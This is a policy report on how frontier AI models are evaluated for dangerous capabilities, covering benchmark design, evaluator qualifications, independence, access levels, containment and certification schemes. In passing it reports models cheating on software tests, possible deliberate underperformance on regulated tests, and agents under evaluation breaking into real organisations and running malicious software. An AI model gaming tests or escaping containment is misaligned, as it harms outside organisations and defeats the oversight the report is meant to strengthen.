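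NIST has also published a statistical report, AI 800-3, to improve how evaluators analyse benchmark results. NIST used 22 models and three benchmarks to show how to separate the sources of variation in scores. This would help with a problem that Meta acknowledges in its own report, where a single confidence interval combines uncertainty from random variation in the model's answers with uncertainty from using a limited number of questions. Asking the same 101 virology questions a thousand times would almost eliminate the first kind of uncertainty, but would not show how the model would do on different questions.

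### Keeping a standard test useful

The easiest way to make results comparable is to give every model the same questions. But the longer evaluators use a set of questions, the more likely it is to leak into training data. Private questions reduce this risk but make the test harder for outsiders to check. According to the newsletter *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models using nine public benchmarks and one internal test. The newsletter also reports that TRAINS, a US government group that will test upcoming models, had not disclosed its benchmarks.

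A trusted organisation can keep the questions secret and run the test for everyone. In 2026, NIST began a voluntary programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation. It gives developers common scoring and test data that their models have not seen (Defense One, 2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* says this should make the results more objective than conventional public benchmarks. The first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet test for dangerous capabilities.

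Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop them from becoming outdated. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Once a model can handle most of the shorter tasks, its estimated time horizon depends heavily on those five.

Teaching to the test is a separate problem because it can happen without a leak. If developers know that regulators will test virology troubleshooting, they could train a model to do badly on it and leave similar abilities untouched, and they might do this without meaning to deceive anyone. After Amazon trained its model on the problems its study had found, a second study with the same scenarios could show only that the model was safer in those scenarios. New scenarios of similar difficulty would better test whether the improvement was general.

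Evaluators can limit all three problems by replacing the questions in each new version and keeping the threat model, scoring rule and decision rule the same. They would have to rerun some older models on the new questions to keep scores comparable, as with Microsoft's changing suite of benchmarks.

This works less well when new models fail in new ways. A new set of questions might lower one model's score by 10 points and another's by 20, particularly if the second model had seen some of the old questions. Using several older models from different developers would reveal such differences. Evaluators would also need continued access to those models, which is easy when the weights are open but otherwise depends on the developer.

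## What makes an evaluator qualified?

Two evaluators can follow the same protocol and still reach different conclusions, for example if one mistakes a software fault for a limit of the model's ability. A qualified evaluator needs knowledge of the field in which the model may be dangerous, skill in testing AI models, independence from the developer, enough security to protect what it learns, and the means to contain a model during a test. An evaluator that lacks any of these can overlook a dangerous capability or introduce a new risk.

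### Knowing the field and knowing how to test

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about a dangerous chemical. A tester who knows no chemistry might ask about it by its usual name, get a refusal and conclude that the safeguard works. A chemist would know other notations for the same compound and try those too, as the Frontier Model Forum points out in its report on third-party assessments. She could also judge whether any answer the model gave would work in practice.

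A subject expert who has never tested an AI model could still misjudge what it can do. If the software that connects the model to its tools crashes, the model fails the task however much chemistry it knows, and the expert might record this as inability. Changes in a test's format are also easy to overlook. OpenAI's easier version of the virology test may have hidden the improvement from o1 to o3, and a virologist could have checked every answer without noticing this.

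Even specialists in testing disagree about how much to trust their methods. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel argues in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex, because testing a whole system or a group of agents adds new sources of variation.

The Forum says few people have both kinds of skill and wants programmes to train more. Until then, an organisation can put a chemist and an engineer on the same team, as long as each has time to check the other's work.

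### Three jobs for an outside assessor

The right mix of skills depends on the job. The Forum describes three functions that outside assessors perform for its members:

| Function | What the assessor does | Skills it needs most | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Checks the developer's own tests and conclusions | Statistics, evaluation methods, knowledge of the field | Full documentation and, for rerunning tests, a nearly identical model |
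| Robustness | Tests the model by its own methods, or attacks the safeguards | Elicitation, threat modelling, red teaming, knowledge of the field | A representative model, and perhaps one with little safety training |
| Supplementation | Adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks | Deep specialist knowledge and credibility in the field | Close contact with the internal team |

An assessor can check a result by rerunning the developer's tests, usually the ones with surprising scores or scores near a threshold. This can expose coding errors or a score that depends on the exact wording of the prompt. An assessor can also review a test's design, for example by asking whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology.

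Other assessors review the developer's argument for releasing the model. They need experience with structured safety arguments to notice when a developer treats a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence of safety. Someone who reads only the documents will miss faults that appear when the test runs.

Robustness work can catch errors that a rerun would repeat. If the developer's questions are too easy, another team that reruns them will get the same misleading score, but METR or Apollo Research might expose the problem by using their own tasks. The Forum warns that the quality of these outside methods varies.

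In supplementation, the assessor helps the developer produce an assessment rather than checking one. A biosecurity specialist who designed a developer's test would be reviewing her own work if the developer later hired her to confirm the results. A developer that reports "external expert involvement" should therefore state whether the experts helped produce the assessment or checked it.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

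The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the most detailed official requirements for evaluators. According to the European Commission, it concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models.

Appendix 3.4 covers the teams that conduct evaluations, including a provider's own staff. Each team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code lists three "indicative" qualifications for either kind of expertise:

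- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is too new for that, equivalent experience from study or from related work

The provider must also give the team adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and information such as relevant training data and past results. It must supply enough computation and staff, as well as engineers who can find bugs and refusals that make a capability look weaker than it is.

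The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an evaluation time that suits most risks and methods. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 weekdays from first access to final report. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model as well. They must have significant expertise in the risk, be skilled and experienced in evaluating models, and have appropriate information security. If they need to see commercial secrets, they must agree to protect them. The provider must give them the same kinds of access, information, time and resources as it gives its own team. It must not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of their tests without their express permission. This restriction makes it harder for the provider to learn the questions and train its next model on them.

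The Code's glossary defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control, with contract terms and a conflict-of-interest policy to protect that freedom. A developer's separate internal safety team would not qualify, even though the Forum accepts sufficiently independent employees for some robustness work.

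The Code exempts a provider from using external evaluators if its model passes the "similarly safe or safer" test, or if the provider searches early and still fails to appoint anyone adequately qualified. Its example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the evaluators then need 20 business days for their tests, the provider has to start looking at least eight weeks before it wants the results.

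A provider that uses the second exemption must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give that uncertainty. The exemption also creates an awkward incentive, because stricter qualifications make it easier for a provider to report that it found nobody who met them.

### Do detailed credentials exclude useful expertise?

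The wording on credentials was controversial while the Code was in draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that qualifications such as a PhD describe one type of assessor, and that no standard or evidence shows this type does better work. It also noted that in a large company, researchers may design an evaluation while security engineers run it. It called for the criteria to stay optional until verifiable standards existed.

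In cybersecurity, requiring evaluators to have a PhD could exclude better-qualified people. Someone who left school at 18 and has spent ten years finding flaws in real networks may be a better judge of a model's attack than a computer scientist with a doctorate in an unrelated topic.

The final text largely resolves this objection. The qualifications are only indicative, and the self-taught expert would meet the third one through her years of work. The team as a whole must have both kinds of expertise, so a virologist's PhD does not make up for a lack of skill with AI models. This matters in practice, since some of the experienced biologists in ABC-Bench lost marks for programming errors.

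Some list of credentials is worth keeping, since without one a provider could call any employee qualified, and a regulator would have little basis for disagreeing. The word "equivalent" brings back part of this problem, because somebody has to decide what ten years of hacking, for example, is equivalent to. Neither the submission nor the Code cites evidence on whether people with these credentials are better at finding dangerous capabilities. Organisers could test candidates more directly by hiding a harmless ability in a model and seeing who finds it.

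The submission also argued that external assessment should be voluntary, because the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing and there were too few expert assessors for a general requirement. The Code kept the requirement, but it exempts providers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one, which partly deals with the shortage.

### Scoring evaluators

In 2026 the EU's AI Office began working out what "adequately qualified" and "independent" should mean in practice. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to an online workshop about evaluators that providers hire. The workshop did not cover the experts the Commission can appoint itself.

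According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected took part in the discussion on 15 July. They responded positively overall but raised concerns, asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The office published its written response on 21 October and described it as its current view, which may change.

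Any such system needs a rule for whether a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Suppose one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for expertise and 2 for independence, and another gets 6 for each. If the office averaged the scores, their results would be close, at 5.5 and 6. But extra expertise does not make a biased report more trustworthy, so requiring a minimum score on each criterion would be safer than averaging.

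The AI Office has also begun asking providers about their evaluators. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one group of requests covered independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the companies that received the requests.

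On 27 November the AI Office announced another workshop, for January 2027, on "embedded" evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks which further qualifications embedded evaluators need, and whether the AI Office or someone else should grade them. It also asks how to give evaluators credit for work that confidentiality agreements prevent them from showing. This is difficult because the evaluators with the most relevant experience may be less able to publish their work than others.

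### Why skill is wasted without access

A skilled evaluator can still miss a capability if the developer restricts what she can do with the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time.

Evaluators can have three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, they send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators see all of the internals and fine-tune the model.

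Charnock and colleagues argue that giving evaluators more access reduces false negatives, meaning dangerous capabilities that go undetected. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who sent 500 queries would have a 61% chance of never seeing it. If she could see the probability the model assigns to each word, she could calculate the chance of that answer directly, but only if she already knew which answer to look for. If she could fine-tune the model, she could also check whether a little training made the answer common.

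Information helps evaluators decide where to look. For example, if they know the developer tested the model only with written questions, they can concentrate on photographs. With enough time, they can fix faults and write tests for the new model instead of reusing old ones. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

More access can also prevent false alarms. An evaluator with time to rerun a test that a model unexpectedly passed may find that the model succeeded because the answer had leaked.

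The paper combines these parts into three access levels, which do not cover time:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

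Charnock and colleagues believe that these levels match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code, which does not define those standards. The labels would let an evaluator report its access in a few characters, and readers would know how much confidence to place in a negative result.

However, matching access to the expected jump in capability is partly circular. A developer that underestimates a new model would classify it as a minor update and grant evaluators AL1, the level least likely to reveal the mistake. The developer could reduce this risk by occasionally granting evaluators deeper access to a model that seems unremarkable.

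Evaluators also rely on conversations with a developer's staff, and they will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors.

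### Independence from the developer

An evaluator with full access may still hesitate to publish a result if it fears losing the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. An AI evaluator that sold a developer advice on safeguards and then assessed those safeguards would have a similar conflict of interest.

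Many AI evaluators are small, so one developer's fees can easily make up a large share of their income. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators' staff may still hold shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sees a possible conflict of interest even in the ordinary arrangement, in which evaluators contract with the companies they assess (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

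The Code prohibits financial dependence but does not define it. Few people would call an evaluator dependent if fees from a provider made up 5% of its income, but most would at 80%. The cases in between need a rule, which the AI Office's scoring system could supply.

Evaluators have proposed their own rules in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026 signed by more than 100 people. It states that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they embed or have other significant business with them, and that payment must not depend on the findings. It also calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, free to publish where their conclusions differ. With only one evaluator, the public could not tell whether a mild report was warranted or the evaluator was lenient.

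The same forum has a longer standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that it leaves large gaps. By his reading, its employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, once consulted for it, or have a pending job offer from it. He also objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by the developer's competitors but does not expressly bar those competitors from controlling an evaluator. The Code's definition is similarly limited, because it mentions only dependence on the provider whose model is being tested.

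Stricter rules, such as a two-year waiting period between jobs, could close those gaps. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report may not get the next model to test. The developer never has to make this threat openly, so no disclosure form would record it. Developers would lose this power only if somebody else chose the evaluators or guaranteed their access.

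Independence also depends on who controls the final report. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic says this does not describe all of its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval of the full text, and that evaluators may disclose any major redactions.

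A right to approve an evaluator's report gives a developer more control than a right to redact it. If the developer can only black out passages, and the evaluator can say whether the missing passages affect the conclusion, readers at least know that something is missing. A developer with a right of approval could block the whole report.

### Protecting what evaluators learn

Developers have good reasons to protect some information. An evaluator testing for biological weapons may hold both a version of the model that refuses nothing and a list of the prompts that produced the most dangerous answers. Anyone who stole these would get the dangerous help without defeating the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

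They think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can work through a controlled interface without receiving the model's weights, use accounts that expire, and read sensitive documents in a supervised room. A log can record what each person opened. The EU's Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change an unreleased model's weights.

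Some security measures make evaluators less independent. According to Reuters, proposals under discussion include having a developer's employees observe embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers could prevent leaks, but they would also learn which tests the evaluators were running. A ban on working for two developers at once would make evaluators more reliant on one source of income and leave each developer with fewer evaluators to draw on, when few people are qualified.

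### Keeping the model contained

An evaluator can protect every document and still let the model do damage. Jefferson Public Radio reports that in 2026, agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real businesses and government websites.

Anthropic disclosed some of these incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The evaluations dated back to April and were misconfigured, so the people who set up and checked the test environments were primarily responsible. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.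 Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was running the evaluation and responsible for keeping its agents isolated. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established that its agents were probably behind the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

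Government evaluators face the same problem, as AISI found when agents that it had deliberately given internet access took unauthorised action against real targets.

These failures call for different precautions. Someone who did not build the test environment can catch a misconfiguration by checking before the test that the environment has no route to real systems. If a model might find its own way out, evaluators need several independent barriers and an alarm that stops the run. If a test requires internet access, they need to limit what the agent can reach and have it watched by someone who can intervene.

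Good statistical practice requires evaluators to repeat their tests, which makes containment more important. If one run in 1,000 reached a real system, an evaluator who did ten runs would have a 1% chance of causing an incident, and one who did 1,000 would have a 63% chance.

The Code's list of qualifications for external evaluators includes information security, which protects the developer's secrets, but does not mention containment. Elsewhere, the Code requires providers to sandbox their models to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. Neither rule requires an evaluator to show that it can keep a test from harming outsiders.

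A small evaluator may not be able to build its own secure enclosure. It could run its tests on the developer's systems, where a larger security team can watch for an escape. But that team would need to analyse what the model was doing, which the Code forbids without the evaluator's permission. The evaluator could permit automatic alarms that react to outside connections while keeping its questions and the model's answers private.

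## Who certifies or appoints evaluators?

Suppose a virologist and an engineer start a company to test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. They have the experience that the EU's Code of Practice calls for, but a developer or regulator that has never worked with them can't easily check this. An outside body could vouch for them by certifying them as individuals, accrediting their company, putting it on an official register, or appointing it to carry out a particular evaluation.

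| Arrangement | What the authority decides | Example | ISO/IEC standard | Does it cover dangerous-capability tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying persons | Whether someone has the required knowledge and skills | Certified Artificial Intelligence Practitioner | 17024 | Not specifically |
| Accrediting organisations | Whether a company is competent at a stated kind of work | Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | 17025 for laboratories; 17021-1 and 42006 for certifiers of AI management systems | 17025 could; 42006 does not |
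| Official registers | Whether a company has supplied the required information and follows rules of conduct | California's AI Auditor Registry | None | Only if the tests count as audits under the law |
| Appointment | Whether someone is suitable to evaluate models for the authority | The European Commission's independent experts | None | Yes |

In Singapore, a company without accreditation can still test AI systems, though it may find fewer clients. California, by contrast, will ban companies that aren't on its register from selling the audits its law covers.

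### What the ISO/IEC standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards for organisations that test and certify. None of the standards in the table deals specifically with dangerous capabilities.

The ISO/IEC 17024 standard governs how organisations that certify people set and run their examinations, but those organisations choose the subject. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of the Certified Artificial Intelligence Practitioner, a certificate accredited under this standard that emphasises practical skills across industries. A certifier could offer an examination in dangerous-capability evaluation under the same standard, but it would first have to decide what candidates should know.

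Existing certificates would show little about the virologist's ability as an evaluator. BCS, the British professional body for IT, offers one in AI testing for software testers, data analysts and managers who want a basic understanding of the subject. To earn it, she would first need a general certificate in software testing. Neither certificate would show whether she can tell a workable virology protocol from a plausible but useless one.

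ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard for laboratory testing and calibration, according to UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service. A laboratory is accredited for particular tests and must show that it can perform them reliably. A virology benchmark would suit this approach fairly well, because it has fixed questions and a scoring rule. Expert red teaming would be harder to accredit, since two virologists might follow up the same answer with different questions. Even for the benchmark, accreditation would mainly show that the company ran it correctly. Someone would still have to establish that a model with a high score could give a novice real help.

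Standards for AI management systems are further from model testing. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including policies and procedures for handling risk. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems, beyond those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. UKAS ran a pilot to accredit such certifiers, with seven in the first group and twelve more applying. One of the seven, BSI (2025), announced in November 2025 that it was the first to receive UKAS accreditation for this work.

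UKAS therefore checks BSI, and BSI checks a developer's management system. Neither has to find out whether the developer's model can help with a weapon. A developer could have a valid certificate and still miss a dangerous capability because its virology questions were too easy.

CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, has begun accrediting companies that test the security of generative AI systems, which comes somewhat closer to certifying evaluators of dangerous capabilities. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, conventional security testers may have no experience of weaknesses such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The accreditation covers attacks on AI systems, and a company that is good at tricking a chatbot into leaking data may still be poor at measuring whether the chatbot could break into a network.

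Accreditors may soon have a more relevant method to check against. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. The standard would cover how to run these tests, so accreditors would still need separate criteria for the people running them.

### How the European Commission appoints experts

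Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider hires its own external evaluators. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the Commission chooses these experts.

The Commission normally publishes an open call with selection criteria. It can use the call to create a standing list of experts and later pick from it without another competition. It can also appoint experts directly from its scientific panel, or use a separate procedure under the EU's financial rules.

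The regulation leaves the detailed qualifications to each call, so the Commission can ask for virologists in one and network specialists in another. This is better than requiring the same credentials of every evaluator, but outsiders can't judge how demanding the criteria are until they see a call.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more specific. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider:

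- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- the expert's contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months
- any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission

The expert must also declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. Unlike the Code's definition of independence, the regulation covers links with a provider's competitors. It also treats earlier work for the Commission as relevant, perhaps because an evaluator that relied on the Commission for repeat business might hesitate to disappoint it.

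The Commission only has to take these links into account, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an evaluator. A strict ban would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, who learned to test frontier models by working with the companies that build them. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI in November 2026. If it did so under a contract and applied to the Commission in early 2027, the Commission would have to weigh that contract against SecureBio's expertise. The regulation sets no formula for this and no limit on the share of an evaluator's income that may come from providers.

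A provider can object to an expert by submitting written reasons. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the AI Act's criteria. This standard makes it difficult for a provider to remove an evaluator merely for being critical. The Commission may also dismiss an expert who stops protecting confidential information or whose changed circumstances raise serious doubts about their independence.

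Appointed experts may also get much deeper access than a developer would normally offer. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the provider's employees can use. It can also order the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity, if this is necessary to protect the evaluation.

Bak-Coleman raised the problem that an evaluator who publishes a damaging report may not get access to the next model. Appointment by a public authority partly solves this, because the provider cannot retaliate by refusing access to the Commission's experts. But an expert who also sells services to developers could still lose that work.

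### The scientific panel

The panel's 60 experts advise the EU's AI Office and national authorities. According to the European Commission, the panel's main tasks are to warn the office about systemic risks, advise on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models, and support market surveillance. Its members cover areas such as capability evaluation, cyber offence, misuse and the measurement of computation.

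Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. The Commission allowed at most three from any one country and preferred the under-represented gender when candidates were equally qualified. It publishes members' biographies and declarations of interest, so outsiders can check for some conflicts. Two members, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, helped write the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. They would know the rules in detail, but they might be less inclined to conclude that the Code's tests are the wrong ones.

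Direct appointment would save time in an emergency because the Commission could appoint a suitable panel member without publishing a call. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and a similar incident could require an urgent evaluation. Most members work in academia, however, so it would be hard to use them as full-time testing staff. The Commission would probably still need outside companies for long evaluations that require engineers and secure computers.

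### Singapore's accreditation programme

Singapore has started with a programme to certify companies that test AI systems. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), announced it in May 2026. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported that the foundation wanted to help businesses find capable testers, because nobody had clearly defined what a qualified AI testing company was.

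The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists five criteria:

- **Technical competence:** the company can perform the specific testing services it claims to offer, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications based on language models.
- **Good standing:** it has a relevant track record and is committed to doing business in Singapore.
- **Finances:** it is financially sustainable.
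- **Operations:** it has the staff and systems to do the work.
- **Business scope:** its actual abilities match the business it has declared.

The programme launched on 14 October with five companies: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that accreditation recognises particular testing skills and does not mean a company can test every type of AI system. On the same day, IMDA released a guide to testing agents, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026).

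The programme covers generative AI applications, such as a bank's chatbot, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations usually concern the underlying model. The two overlap because testers may try to make a chatbot write malicious software or give dangerous advice, as The Straits Times explains, but this tests the chatbot's safeguards rather than the model's underlying capability. The published criteria do not mention human uplift trials or threat models for biological weapons.

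Some criteria also have little to do with skill at testing. The virologist and the engineer could be turned away because their company had little money and no plans to work in Singapore, even if they had the best virology test available. Financial stability matters for independence, because a client can more easily pressure a company that is close to bankruptcy. But it is not evidence that the company would notice a dangerous capability.

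The foundation charges no fees, which helps small companies. Accreditation lasts 12 months, so companies must show every year that their skills are up to date. Even a year is long in this field. If the length of task that leading models can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that time. Methods that worked well on the models available at accreditation might be badly out of date by the end.

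The foundation acknowledges that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe. The tests cover an agreed set of risks at one moment, so they leave out changes after the test, new kinds of risk and connections to other companies' systems.

### Why the UK is starting with people

The UK government considered the same problem in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) and chose a different first step. "Assurance" here means checking whether an AI system is trustworthy, for example by auditing a recruitment tool for bias. Most of this work is unrelated to weapons, and the government's AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models separately.

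The government compared three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying companies' processes, and accrediting the companies themselves. It decided to start with individuals. A group of professional bodies and other organisations would first write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills the work requires, and list the information evaluators need from their clients. A certificate or professional register could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors, because auditing is relatively mature.

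The government gave several reasons for postponing process certification. Companies often combine methods differently for each client, so a single certificate would not fit every combination. Best practice is still developing, and a certificate could suggest agreement where none exists. It could also discourage companies from improving a certified method, since they might have to get the new version certified too. The roadmap cites a cybersecurity scheme in which approval took six months to a year on average, and many companies stayed out because of the cost.

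Accreditation is also difficult, because accreditors need standards to check companies against and few existed in 2025, and because the companies' work varies so much that a single set of requirements would be hard to write. The government therefore thought accredited certification of companies' management systems might be more feasible in the near term.

According to the roadmap, nobody knows exactly which skills assurance professionals need, which weakens the case for starting with people. Companies mostly train their own auditors, partly because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. But a description of skills is easier to revise than a certified process, and some skills, such as statistics and careful reading of a model's answers, will still be useful after particular tests, such as today's jailbreaks, have stopped working.

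For dangerous capabilities, however, certifying individuals would leave a lot unchecked. An evaluation needs several kinds of expertise, and some requirements, such as a secure enclosure for the model, apply to the organisation. A company whose virologist and engineer both held certificates would still be unqualified if they ran their tests on an unprotected laptop.

### California's two laws

California enacted two related laws on 9 September 2026 and made its Government Operations Agency responsible for both. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the first requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The virologist's company would need to register if its tests count as covered audits.

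To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and gives the agency specified information. The official summary mentions no test of skill. The register will therefore mainly identify auditors and give the public a place to report misconduct. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

A registered auditor must give the audited company a report, with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. Auditors must not look for a job with a company while auditing it, or accept an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the summary of the final version mentions only the ban on job-seeking during the audit. An auditor who hoped for a job with the company could still be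 lenient and apply soon after the audit ended.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements if they meet certain conditions. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, the state's accountancy board must investigate. This arrangement avoids applying two sets of conduct rules to the same people. But knowing how to audit a company's accounts does not prepare anyone to judge a model's advice about viruses.

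The second law focuses more on expertise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) says it creates a category called independent verification organisations. To be designated, an organisation must have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model, and in identifying the measures and methods for doing so. By 1 January 2028, the agency must take steps to select and regulate these organisations. It must also convene working groups to help identify standards, and report their findings to the Legislature. Designated organisations must report annually, starting no sooner than a year after designation.

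The official summary mentions no duty for developers to hire a designated organisation. Designation would still give developers and the public a list of organisations whose expertise the state had examined, which the auditor register would not provide. The list's usefulness will depend on criteria that the agency has yet to develop.

### When developers choose their own evaluators

Until such schemes are working, developers mostly choose their own evaluators. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an agreement with President Trump that covers the use of an external auditor. But the agreement is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so a company that hired a lenient auditor would not breach any legal duty under it.

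Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to embed outside evaluators have the same weakness, because the companies themselves negotiate the terms with the evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for such arrangements create no authority that could enforce them.

A public authority could improve this arrangement without paying for every evaluation. For instance, it could keep a list of approved evaluators and assign one to each developer, and the developer would still pay the fee. The evaluator would have less reason to please the developer, because a favourable report would not win it the next contract.

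### Are the methods ready for certification?

Practitioners have a strong practical argument for accrediting evaluators soon. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance company BABL AI, explains that clients can't tell which companies are able to do the work. They can look up a company's staff online, but an impressive profile doesn't show whether someone has ever tested a model. Brown would set up accreditation before any of the profession's other infrastructure.

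Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance company, raises the separate issue of independence. He argues that people will suspect bias as long as clients pay their evaluators, so an accreditor independent of both should oversee them and check that everyone follows the same rules. Brown and Sullivan both work for companies that could gain business from a recognised credential, but Singapore's AI Verify Foundation describes the difficulty clients face in much the same way.

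Waiting also has drawbacks. Developers already release models based on outside evaluations, and the EU expects evaluators to be "adequately qualified". Without a formal way for evaluators to show competence, clients rely on reputation and personal contacts. That favours the few organisations that developers already know, and the virologist's new company might never get a chance to prove itself.

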